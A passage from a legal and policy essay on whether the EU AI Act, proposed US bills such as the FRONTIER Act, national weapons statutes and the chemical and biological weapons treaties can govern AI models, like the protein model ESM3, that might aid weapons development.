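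The Commission's guidelines suggest treating a model as general-purpose if its training took more than 10^23 operations and it can generate language, or images or video from text. ESM3 comes in versions with 1.4 billion, 7 billion and 98 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a model). Qureshi and colleagues report 1.07 × 10^24 training operations for the smallest version, but that figure almost certainly belongs to the largest. A common estimate of training operations is six times the number of parameters times the number of tokens (small units of data) used in training. By that estimate, one pass through the 771 billion tokens they report would take the smallest version about 6.5 × 10^21 operations. It would have needed about 165 passes to reach the published figure, while the largest would have needed between two and three.

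The correction makes the gap wider. The largest version is about ten times above the guidelines' threshold for a general-purpose model, but about nine times below the threshold for systemic risk. The smallest is probably about 15 times below even the lower threshold, and it is the version its developer can control least, because anyone can download it. EvolutionaryScale runs the other two on its own servers with safety filters.

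Even a much larger ESM3 trained with more computing power might not qualify, because it produces proteins and not human language. The guidelines treat language as a sign of generality because a model can use it to communicate, store knowledge and reason. They also list models of weather or physical systems as examples outside the category.

The Act itself is less clear. It requires "significant generality" and the ability to perform a wide range of distinct tasks, without specifying whether many tasks within one science are enough. One of its recitals, which explain the law's aims, suggests that a model with at least a billion parameters and large-scale training should count as general. Annex XIII, which lists criteria for designating systemic-risk models, includes biological sequences as a type of input and output. Including them would be odd if lawmakers had meant to exclude every biology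 model. The better reading is that the Act can cover some biology models and that the guidelines have narrowed its scope.

American law has much the same gap. SB 53 and the FRONTIER Act cover only models with broad training data and "generality of output", and the largest ESM3 model falls below their computing threshold by a factor of more than 90. California's legislature acknowledged in SB 53 that smaller models might one day pose catastrophic risks and need further legislation. So far, the state has done more to regulate a later step, gene synthesis. *California's nation-leading AI framework just got stronger* (Governor of California, 2026) announces AB 1864, which requires gene synthesis companies to verify customers and check what they are sending.

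### Four ways to close the gap

The quickest fix would be for the Commission to treat ESM3 as a general-purpose model and then designate it as a systemic-risk model under Article 51. The article allows this for a model below the computing threshold if its capabilities are equivalent to those of the most advanced models. EvolutionaryScale could challenge the decision, and only the EU's Court of Justice can give a binding interpretation of the Act. The company could also invoke the Act's exemption for models that exist solely for scientific research, though ESM3's commercial uses make that a weak defence.

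Another fix, which the Commission can make alone, is to revise the guidelines so that a model can qualify by performing many different tasks within one field. Qureshi and colleagues would combine this with designation, which is sensible because other developers would then know what to expect.

The most durable fix would be to amend the Act so that the Commission could designate any sufficiently dangerous model, general-purpose or not. The legal test would then fit the rule's purpose, since a narrow model can also help someone make a weapon. Amending the Act could take years.

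Finally, the EU could add biological models to its export control list or write rules for them into the proposed Biotech Act. Export controls wouldn't stop misuse within the EU, and they generally exempt software that is already public, so they would do little to restrict the open version of ESM3.

### What Congress has proposed

Republican congressman Jay Obernolte and Democratic congresswoman Lori Trahan introduced the FRONTIER Act on 23 July 2026. They took it from a broader draft, the Great American AI Act, according to the Washington Examiner's *Bipartisan AI oversight bill introduced in House*. The bill would make the framework and reporting duties federal and add yearly audits. It would also require developers with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending over three years to hire an independent, government-licensed evaluator.

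Evaluators would judge whether a developer's precautions are good enough for its models' expected benefits to outweigh their catastrophic risks. This standard favours general models, because a chatbot that helps hundreds of millions of people has large benefits to weigh against a small chance of mass poisoning. A tool that only designs toxins would do much worse, but the bill doesn't cover narrow tools.

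An evaluator that found an imminent catastrophic risk would have 72 hours to refer the model to the Commerce Secretary, according to the Office of Rep. Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026). The bill would protect evaluators from lawsuits over catastrophes unless a victim could prove wilful misconduct. A careless evaluator could lose its licence but wouldn't have to compensate anyone.

Section 8 comes closest in the bill to a power of refusal. It would allow the Secretary to suspend or restrict a model's development, release or internal use. A provisional order could last 45 days and a final order 90, with renewals if the Secretary made new findings. A developer could get a hearing at which the Secretary would have to justify the order. Unless it had a constitutional claim, the developer would generally have to wait for a final order before going to court.

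The emergency power may be broader than its name suggests. The House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) defines an imminent catastrophic risk as "a present or impending catastrophic risk", and a catastrophic risk is any foreseeable and material risk of the listed harms. Under a literal reading, the Secretary could suspend a model that could give serious help with weapons, even if nobody is planning an attack. A developer would argue that "imminent" has to mean more than that, and a court might well agree.

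Section 8 would also be federal officials' only way to restrict a frontier model on the ground of imminent catastrophic risk. The Justice Department could no longer use section 177 or 229D for that purpose, and a letter like the one Commerce sent Anthropic in June would be unenforceable if it relied on the same ground. The government could probably still sue a developer that was knowingly helping a particular poisoner, because the ground would then be the crime, not the model's general danger. This limit on officials applies only to frontier models, so it wouldn't affect a suit over a small biology tool.

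The bill would stop states from newly requiring developers to disclose catastrophic risks, undergo outside audits or report incidents. Trahan's office lists SB 53 and RAISE among the laws the bill targets. The same ban would prevent states from requiring developers to get state approval before releasing a frontier model. States could probably still license specialised biology tools, because the bill's definition of catastrophic risk refers only to frontier models.

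Congress should correct two faults in the bill. Officials could raise its thresholds but not lower them, even if smaller models became more dangerous. The bill also numbers its definitions but refers to them by letter. Its definition of a frontier developer therefore points to a "subsection (l)" that doesn't exist, though a court could probably work out the meaning.

An earlier bill, the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, went further on testing. Introduced by Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal in 2025, it would require developers above a computing threshold to submit their models to the Department of Energy for testing before putting them on the market (Biometric Update, *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI*). Compulsory testing is an important part of a licence, but it keeps a dangerous model off the market only if somebody can act on a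 bad result.

On 9 September 2026 OpenAI asked Congress for national rules, including "alignment-evaluation gates" before deployment (Stanciuc, 2026, *OpenAI asks Congress for mandatory national AI safety rules before it adjourns*). Alignment tests examine whether a model behaves as its developer intends, not how much it could help someone make a chemical or biological weapon. A gate for weapons risk would need its own tests and a pass mark. On 15 September OpenAI endorsed the FRONTIER Act's audits, its first support for a federal mandate of that kind, according to CBS News.

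LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026) shows that the FRONTIER Act was referred to two House committees in July, and lists no further action by early September. Any of these bills that the current Congress hasn't passed when it ends in early January 2027 will lapse, though the FRONTIER Act has sponsors from both parties who could reintroduce it. The gates OpenAI proposed are still only a request.

### Would a licence be worth its cost?

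Supporters of licensing can argue that wrongly delaying a safe model by two months deprives the public of its benefits only for that time, while wrongly publishing the weights of a dangerous model can't be undone, even by fining the developer afterwards. This argument is much weaker for a hosted model, because its developer can add a filter or close the service.

The practical difficulty is deciding which models need a licence. Computing power is easy to measure in advance, but a threshold based on it misses small specialised tools. A capability test would be more accurate, but somebody would have to test many models to find the dangerous ones. Nobody yet has a reliable test of whether a model can help someone develop novel agents.

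Licensing could also slow useful research. Many biological tools come from universities, which release them so that other scientists can check and improve them. The RAISE Act exempts New York's accredited colleges when they do academic research. A similar exemption in a licensing law would protect this research, but it would also leave out many of the tools the law was meant to control.

Large companies could afford the lawyers, tests and delays of licensing more easily than their smaller competitors. Stanciuc remarks that a company asking for regulation usually wants a particular kind. These concerns are more a reason for low fees and public standards than for having no licence, since a demanding standard can be cheap to apply.

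Foreign models are a more serious problem. An American licence could bind companies that offer a Chinese model to American customers, but people can download open weights from abroad and run them privately. The licence would still reduce the number of dangerous models in circulation and might delay the most capable ones. How much the delay helps depends on how soon a comparable foreign model appears, and Chinese open-weight developers have recently been only months behind the leading American companies.

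### Regulating companies or data instead

One alternative is to regulate companies rather than individual models. A company's spending is easier to establish than a model's abilities, and the same safety duties can cover every version it builds, including those it uses only internally. Republican congressman Scott Franklin, a co-sponsor of the FRONTIER Act quoted by the Office of Rep. Obernolte, supports tying the act to investment in AI because this spares smaller innovators. A spending test makes sense for general chatbots, which cost billions to develop, but works badly for biological and chemical tools because a small laboratory can build a dangerous tool.

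Governments could instead control the training data that matter most for weapons work. A biology model is less likely to be good at modifying dangerous viruses if it was never trained on detailed data about them. Some developers already leave such data out voluntarily, including those who built the genome models used to design the sixteen bacterial viruses. But a developer's choice doesn't bind anyone else who can obtain the same data. A legal control would allow only approved scientists to use new, sensitive results, and only in secure facilities, whatever the size of the model they were training.

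Data controls would come too late for data that is already public. They would also work less well for chemistry than for biology, because drug companies need toxicity data to make medicines safe, and much of it has been public for years. Officials would have to define the restricted data narrowly to avoid holding back vaccine research and prompting the same free speech challenges that a licence for publishing models would face.

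### What fits the chemical treaty's approach?

The CWC bans making, keeping or using any toxic chemical as a weapon, but how tightly it controls each chemical depends on the chemical's danger and ordinary uses. Its strictest limits apply to Schedule 1 chemicals, which have few peaceful uses. Schedule 3 includes chemicals such as phosgene, which factories use in large quantities to make plastics. Companies that produce more than a set amount of these chemicals must declare them and accept inspections, but the treaty doesn't require approval for each batch.

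A general chatbot is more like phosgene than a nerve agent because it has so many lawful uses. Weapons danger alone doesn't justify requiring a licence for every version. Company-wide duties, outside evaluation and an emergency power to suspend the chatbot would suit it better, and the FRONTIER Act roughly takes this approach. The purpose ban would still apply to users, and to developers who knowingly help them.

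Data and specialised tools with few uses outside weapons or defensive research are closer to what the treaty controls most strictly. A licence makes more sense for them, particularly before anyone publishes the weights or data. It would affect relatively few people, who could apply as laboratories already do for select agents.

Licensing AI differs from licensing materials because a file can be copied a million times without anyone buying more material. An AI licence would therefore have to control access before release instead of counting copies afterwards. Like most licensing of materials, it would depend on a list, but the list would name types of data and capabilities, so a tool could need a licence even if it was used to design a toxin that nobody had named.

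## Do the treaties oblige states to control AI models?

No treaty against chemical or biological weapons requires a state to license AI models. Both conventions do require members to ban private weapons work and take measures against it, and a UN Security Council resolution puts similar duties on every country. A government might therefore be in breach if it knew a particular model was giving weapons makers serious help and did nothing. It probably isn't in breach merely for letting companies release capable models, because the texts largely leave the choice of measures to each state.

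### What governments have promised

Article III of the BWC mainly restrains governments. It bars members from transferring biological weapons "to any recipient whatsoever" and from helping any state, group of states or international organisation to acquire them. International law attributes a private company's conduct to the state only in limited circumstances, such as when the government directs or controls it. Article III would therefore matter most if a state laboratory published a dangerous model. Even then, the ban on transfers covers only the agents, toxins, weapons and equipment described in Article I, which do not include a model that designs proteins.

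BWC members have treated Article III as a reason for limited export controls. The *Draft final report of the Working Group* (2025) notes that three review conferences called for national controls that allow transfers only for permitted uses, and that six conferences warned members not to use the article to restrict peaceful transfers.

Article IV of the Biological Weapons Convention contains the main duty to regulate private people. Each member must take "any necessary measures to prohibit and prevent" the development, production and possession of biological weapons on its territory or anywhere under its control. A criminal statute satisfies the duty to prohibit, but the duty to prevent requires more, since an unenforced ban prevents very little.

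The CWC is more specific. Under Article VII, a member must make weapons work a crime for people and companies on its territory, and for its own citizens abroad. Article VI adds that members must adopt the measures necessary "to ensure" that toxic chemicals are developed, made and used only for permitted purposes. This demanding requirement covers unlisted chemicals too, but not the tools used to design them.

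Security Council Resolution 1540 binds all UN members, including the few that have joined neither treaty. It requires them to have effective laws against anyone who makes or acquires these weapons outside a state's lawful authority, and against anyone who attempts, assists or finances such work. The resolution doesn't limit who receives the assistance. BWATA's assistance clause doesn't cover help given to lone users, so it would not satisfy the resolution by itself, though the United States can also point to section 2339A and the general law on aiding a crime.

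Resolution 1540 also comes closest to covering an AI model. It requires states to control "related materials", which include technology that someone could use to design a weapon, but only if the technology is covered by a relevant treaty or multilateral arrangement or is on a national control list. A state that hasn't listed biological design tools can therefore argue that it has no duty to control them.

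### Could allowing a release be a breach?

The argument that a state would be in breach starts from the word "prevent". If a model can do much of the work of developing a biological weapon, and a government knows this from its own tests or the developer's, then stopping the developer from releasing it without safeguards looks like a necessary measure. The argument is strongest for published weights, because nobody can take them back.

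The best judicial guidance comes from a case under the Genocide Convention. In *Bosnia and Herzegovina v. Serbia and Montenegro* (2007), the International Court of Justice held that a state must use all means reasonably available to it to prevent genocide, but need not succeed. The duty begins when the state learns, or should normally have learned, of a serious risk of genocide. The court found that Serbia had violated this duty by doing nothing to prevent the massacre at Srebrenica, despite its influence over the Bosnian Serb forces. The judges warned that duties to prevent differ from one treaty to another, so the case is only a guide to Article IV.

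On that approach, a government would have to respond to a serious risk that it knew or should have known about, but it wouldn't be responsible for every poisoning in which someone used a chatbot developed in its country. The court also held that a state breaches the duty to prevent genocide only if genocide takes place. If the same were true of Article IV, a court could find a breach only after somebody had developed a weapon, so the argument would be a poor basis for requiring licences in advance. Article IV is arguably stricter, though, because it requires states to take measures. On that reading, a state with no relevant law at all is in breach before anyone misuses anything.

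A government accused of a breach would reply that licensing is only one possible measure. It could rely instead on criminal law, DNA screening, laboratory rules or safety duties for developers. Practice supports this reply, as Smith and colleagues describe national measures under the BWC as ranging from legislation to codes of conduct and good practices. The treaty also requires members to act through their constitutional processes, which leaves some room for different legal systems. But this requirement doesn't excuse inaction, since a state generally can't use its domestic law to justify breaking a treaty.

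The working group's 2025 draft would have members develop "necessary measures", echoing Article IV, against the deliberate misuse of biology through emerging technologies. But it would also have them take national circumstances into account, and its section on legislation only encourages them to review and update their laws. If all members adopted this wording, it would be good evidence that new technology can require new measures, but weak evidence that any particular measure is compulsory.

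For now the reply is the better argument in ordinary cases, because specialists still disagree about how much help the models give. It would be much weaker if a government's own laboratory found that a model could guide a beginner to a working weapon, and officials still let the developer publish the weights without any other precaution. Ignorance would also be a poor defence if a court asked what the government should have known. Under American criminal law, by contrast, a developer can reduce its legal exposure by not testing.

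Nobody is likely to give an authoritative ruling on this question. A BWC member that suspects a violation can complain to the Security Council under Article VI. Russia did so in 2022, alleging that the United States had supported weapons work in Ukrainian laboratories, but only Russia and China voted for its proposed investigation. Most leading AI developers are American or Chinese, and both countries can veto the Council's decisions.

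### How Britain, Germany and China wrote the bans

Britain passed its Biological Weapons Act in 1974, before the BWC came into force. The Act makes it a crime to develop, produce, stockpile, acquire or retain an agent or toxin of a type and in a quantity that no peaceful purpose justifies, and the maximum sentence is life in prison. Prosecutors could therefore use the Act, unlike section 175(b), to charge a hobbyist with attempting to make a lethal toxin.

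Parliament widened the Act in 2001 to cover anyone who transfers an agent while knowing, or having reason to believe, that somebody will probably use it for a non-peaceful purpose. "Reason to believe" is easier to prove than the knowledge that American prosecutors must show. This would help prosecute a contract laboratory that posted a toxin to an obviously suspicious customer, but not a developer whose AI model supplied only a design, because the offence requires the transfer of an agent.

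The Chemical Weapons Act 1996 bans developing, producing, possessing, using or taking part in transferring a chemical weapon. It also bans installing or constructing equipment with the intention that it be used to produce one. Someone who set up an automated synthesis machine for that purpose would commit a crime even before the machine made any poison. A court might interpret "equipment" broadly enough to include the software that runs the machine, but the developer of a general model would lack the required intention.

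English law reaches helpers mainly through the Serious Crime Act 2007, which applies to all crimes. A person commits an offence by doing something capable of assisting a crime, while believing that the crime will happen and that the act will assist it, even if nobody goes on to commit the crime. In the earlier example, a developer expects about ten of its 100 million users to want a weapon. An English prosecutor could argue that the developer believed an offence would take place, even though it didn't know who would commit it. The developer would answer that wanting a weapon is not the same as making one, and that it expected its safeguards to work. The Act also protects people who acted reasonably. The prosecutor's argument is untested, but it fits the Act's wording better than it fits the American requirement that a helper know of a particular crime.

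Germany goes further. Its War Weapons Control Act forbids anyone to develop, make or acquire biological or chemical weapons, to induce someone else to do so, or to promote such work. Anyone who promotes it intentionally faces at least two years in prison, and anyone who does so through gross negligence faces up to three years or a fine. Parliament created these offences in 1990, after the German company Imhausen-Chemie had helped Libya build a chemical weapons plant.

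That second offence is the clearest departure from American law, under which carelessness is never enough for a weapons conviction. A German developer that ignored alarming test results and published a model for designing viruses could be grossly negligent without knowing of any customer's plans. Prosecutors would probably still have to connect the model to someone's actual weapons work. German courts are also cautious about treating ordinary business services as aiding a crime, and a developer would argue that the same caution should apply to its model.

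The German Act defines weapons by an annexed list, which is a weakness when an agent is novel. The biological entry covers microorganisms, viruses, fungi and toxins in general and names some as examples. The chemical entry mostly names specific chemicals and chemical families. The offence of promoting weapons work should therefore cover help with a newly designed virus, but may not cover help with an unlisted poison.

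China combines a ban with a permit system. Its Biosecurity Law, in force since April 2021, forbids anyone to develop, make, hold or use biological weapons, or to instigate, fund or assist others to obtain them in any way. The law also sorts biotechnology research by risk. Only organisations legally established in China may carry out high-risk and medium-risk work, and they must get official approval or file the project with the authorities.

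That permit is closer to a licence for models than anything in the American, British or German weapons laws. The Chinese law defines biotechnology research broadly, so building a tool that designs viruses might qualify. But the law doesn't mention AI models, and much would depend on how regulators ranked the risk. China separately requires companies to file many public chatbots with regulators, but mainly because of concerns about content and public opinion.

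| Law | Helping a lone individual | Least serious mental state for a helper |
|---|---|---|
| US, BWATA | Not under its own assistance clause | Knowledge |
| US, CWCIA | Covered | Knowledge |
| England, weapons Acts with the 2007 Act | Covered | Belief that the crime will happen and that the act will assist it |
| Germany, War Weapons Control Act | Covered | Gross negligence |
| China, Biosecurity Law | Covered, for biological weapons | The ban itself sets none |

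None of these bans mentions software, but they differ in how they treat assistance. Because all four countries were implementing the same two treaties, this variation supports the view that the treaties let each state choose how to implement them.

### What the OPCW's advisers recommended

The CWC has an organisation, the OPCW, that can study AI on its members' behalf. Its working group on AI had 15 members from 14 countries and reported in March 2026. The group found that software for planning chemical synthesis can now help with choices that used to depend on years of laboratory experience, and can shorten the search for a workable method.

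The group saw risks in cloud laboratories but also a benefit, since the laboratories can keep a digital record of every instruction. The report suggests that checking who logs in and what they ask the machines to do could supplement the traditional monitoring of chemical purchases. For companies that sell synthesis software, it discusses verifying customers' identity and purpose, blocking especially hazardous requests, and testing models for dangerous abilities before deployment.

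The group discusses these ideas but does not make them duties in its 16 recommendations. It recommends that the OPCW keep a current list of vendors, paying special attention to those that don't check their users, and warn them about the risks. It also recommends warning signs, such as unusual query patterns or making toxic chemicals for no legitimate reason, to help national authorities recognise misuse. Half of the recommendations concern the OPCW's own use of AI, for example to process declarations or train inspectors.

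One of those could help with novel agents. The group wants the OPCW to use AI to explore the chemicals related to known warfare agents, including unlisted ones, and to predict how toxic and how detectable they would be. Laboratories could then prepare to identify a poison before anyone used it. Like the file of 40,000 molecules, the results would be dangerous in the wrong hands, so the OPCW would have to guard them closely.

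The group acknowledges that the OPCW has no mandate to govern the misuse of AI. It suggests that the organisation could contribute to certification standards, but only governments could make vendors follow them. It does not recommend that members license models or even require identity checks. Even so, an OPCW-backed standard could matter legally, because a state that ignored it would find it harder to claim that it had adopted the measures necessary under Articles VI and VII.

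### Why the biological treaty has no inspectors

The BWC's negotiators left out inspections in 1971. The Soviet Union opposed them, and biological weapons are hard to verify in any case, since a factory can grow microbes in ordinary equipment and destroy them quickly. Members spent much of the 1990s negotiating a protocol that would have added declarations and visits. The United States rejected it in 2001, arguing that it would fail to catch cheats while exposing the secrets of companies and defence laboratories. The treaty still has only a small support unit, which was given three permanent staff in 2006 and a fourth post in 2023.

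A review conference in 2022 set up the current working group to consider verification and six other subjects. The group decides by consensus, so any member can block the result. In December 2025 it failed to adopt a final report, according to CBW Events' *Closure of WG7, some reflections* (2025), and the talks continued into 2026.

Richard Guthrie reports in CBW Events' *The final day of the penultimate session and some reflections* (2026) that by late August 2026 members of the BWC Working Group had agreed 93.5 percent of the text, at least informally. That figure overstates how close the talks were to success, because agreement on individual paragraphs doesn't bind anyone unless the members accept the whole document, as Guthrie explains in CBW Events' *The Ninth Session of the BWC Working Group* (2026). Iran and Russia had raised objections in recent sessions, and the United States questioned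 references to "legally-binding" verification. The oldest dispute was over transfers of materials and technology. NTI's *Biological Risks Are Growing. The BWC is Working to Keep Up* (2026) describes some states as wanting easier access and others as defending their right to refuse exports.

If members can't agree on when a state may refuse to export a fermenter, they are unlikely to agree on when it should stop a company from publishing an AI model.

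The group's last session opened in Geneva on 7 December 2026 with a video appeal from UN Secretary-General António Guterres, who urged members to reach consensus that week. He pointed out that the treaty has no permanent body to assess new science and no way to verify compliance, according to *UN chief warns against spread of AI-enhanced biological weapons* (The Brussels Times, 2026). The proposals before the session included a mechanism for reviewing science and technology, another for international cooperation, and a path towards stronger verification (*AI boosting biological weapons threat*, Hürriyet Daily News). When the session opened, the group had a nearly complete draft report but had not adopted it.

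Even if states reached consensus, inspections would not begin soon. The 2025 draft proposed a further working group on verification, which would report to the review conference due in 2032. The group would consider declarations, visits and investigations of suspected violations. These measures suit laboratories and factories better than a model downloaded to a private computer.

The science mechanism may matter more for AI. Regular reports from experts the members had chosen would make it harder for a government to say it hadn't known of a serious risk. The reports could also give members a shared account of which models are dangerous. Members would need that account before agreeing on what Article IV requires.

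### Is a new agreement realistic?

In *Negotiating AI Limits and Biological Weapons*, Lewis (2026) considers calls for a treaty on AI and biological weapons "disconnected from reality". Lewis sets out three conditions for successful talks. Governments must see the same threat, as American and Soviet leaders did after the Cuban Missile Crisis. They must also agree that they need to act, but China seems to think it can manage the risk without pausing development, and Russia's view is unclear. The talks must be small, because every extra participant makes agreement harder. Lewis therefore thinks the United Nations is the wrong place to start, and adds that China might join talks mainly to slow American progress.

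Verification is another obstacle. Lewis recalls that earlier negotiators even considered restrictions on breweries, because brewing equipment can also grow weapons. The United States bombed a Sudanese medicine factory in 1998 on the strength of satellite pictures and a soil sample. (The American allegation was about an ingredient of nerve agents, not a biological weapon as Lewis has it, but it illustrates the same difficulty.)

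Lewis is less convincing about the threat itself. Lewis argues that biological weapons are easy to make but so unpredictable that AI won't change the reasons not to use them. That may hold for governments, which fear infecting their own people, but it offers little reassurance about a lone attacker who doesn't expect to survive. The anthrax letters of 2001 showed that somebody will use such a weapon without an army or a delivery system.

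Supporters of international action mostly want to strengthen the BWC, not replace it, and Lewis would also start with the gaps in existing agreements. Khotcholava (2026), in *Strengthening the Biological Weapons Convention to address the biothreat spectrum*, argues that new measures must cover AI-enabled risks along with threats to agriculture and materiel. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) saw an opportunity in President Trump's proposal for "an AI verification system that everyone can trust", because the United States had ended the protocol talks. That system would use AI to detect violations, but it would not control AI models. Smith and colleagues describe such ideas as largely untested and in some cases politically contentious.

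The BWC's history supports both sides. Rival superpowers negotiated it during the Cold War without a biological crisis to prompt them, so Lewis's first condition may be too strict. But the United States had already given up its biological weapons in 1969 and was sacrificing little, whereas it and China are still competing to build better AI. The Soviet Union signed the treaty and then secretly expanded its programme.

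A narrow agreement might be easier to verify than Lewis suggests. Other governments can download and test any model weights that a company publishes, whereas a secret weapons laboratory can look like a brewery. The United States and China could agree not to let their companies publish biological models above a certain level of danger, and each could check whether the other was complying. They would first need to agree on a test of danger, and the deal would not cover models that a government trained in secret.

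Members of the BWC could also act without a new treaty. At the 2027 review conference they could declare that "necessary measures" under Article IV include assessing the most dangerous biological models before publication and requiring remote laboratories to identify their customers. The declaration would need consensus, but not ratification by each country's parliament. Each state could choose a licence, an audit or some other form of review, but it would be much harder for a state to defend having no review at all.
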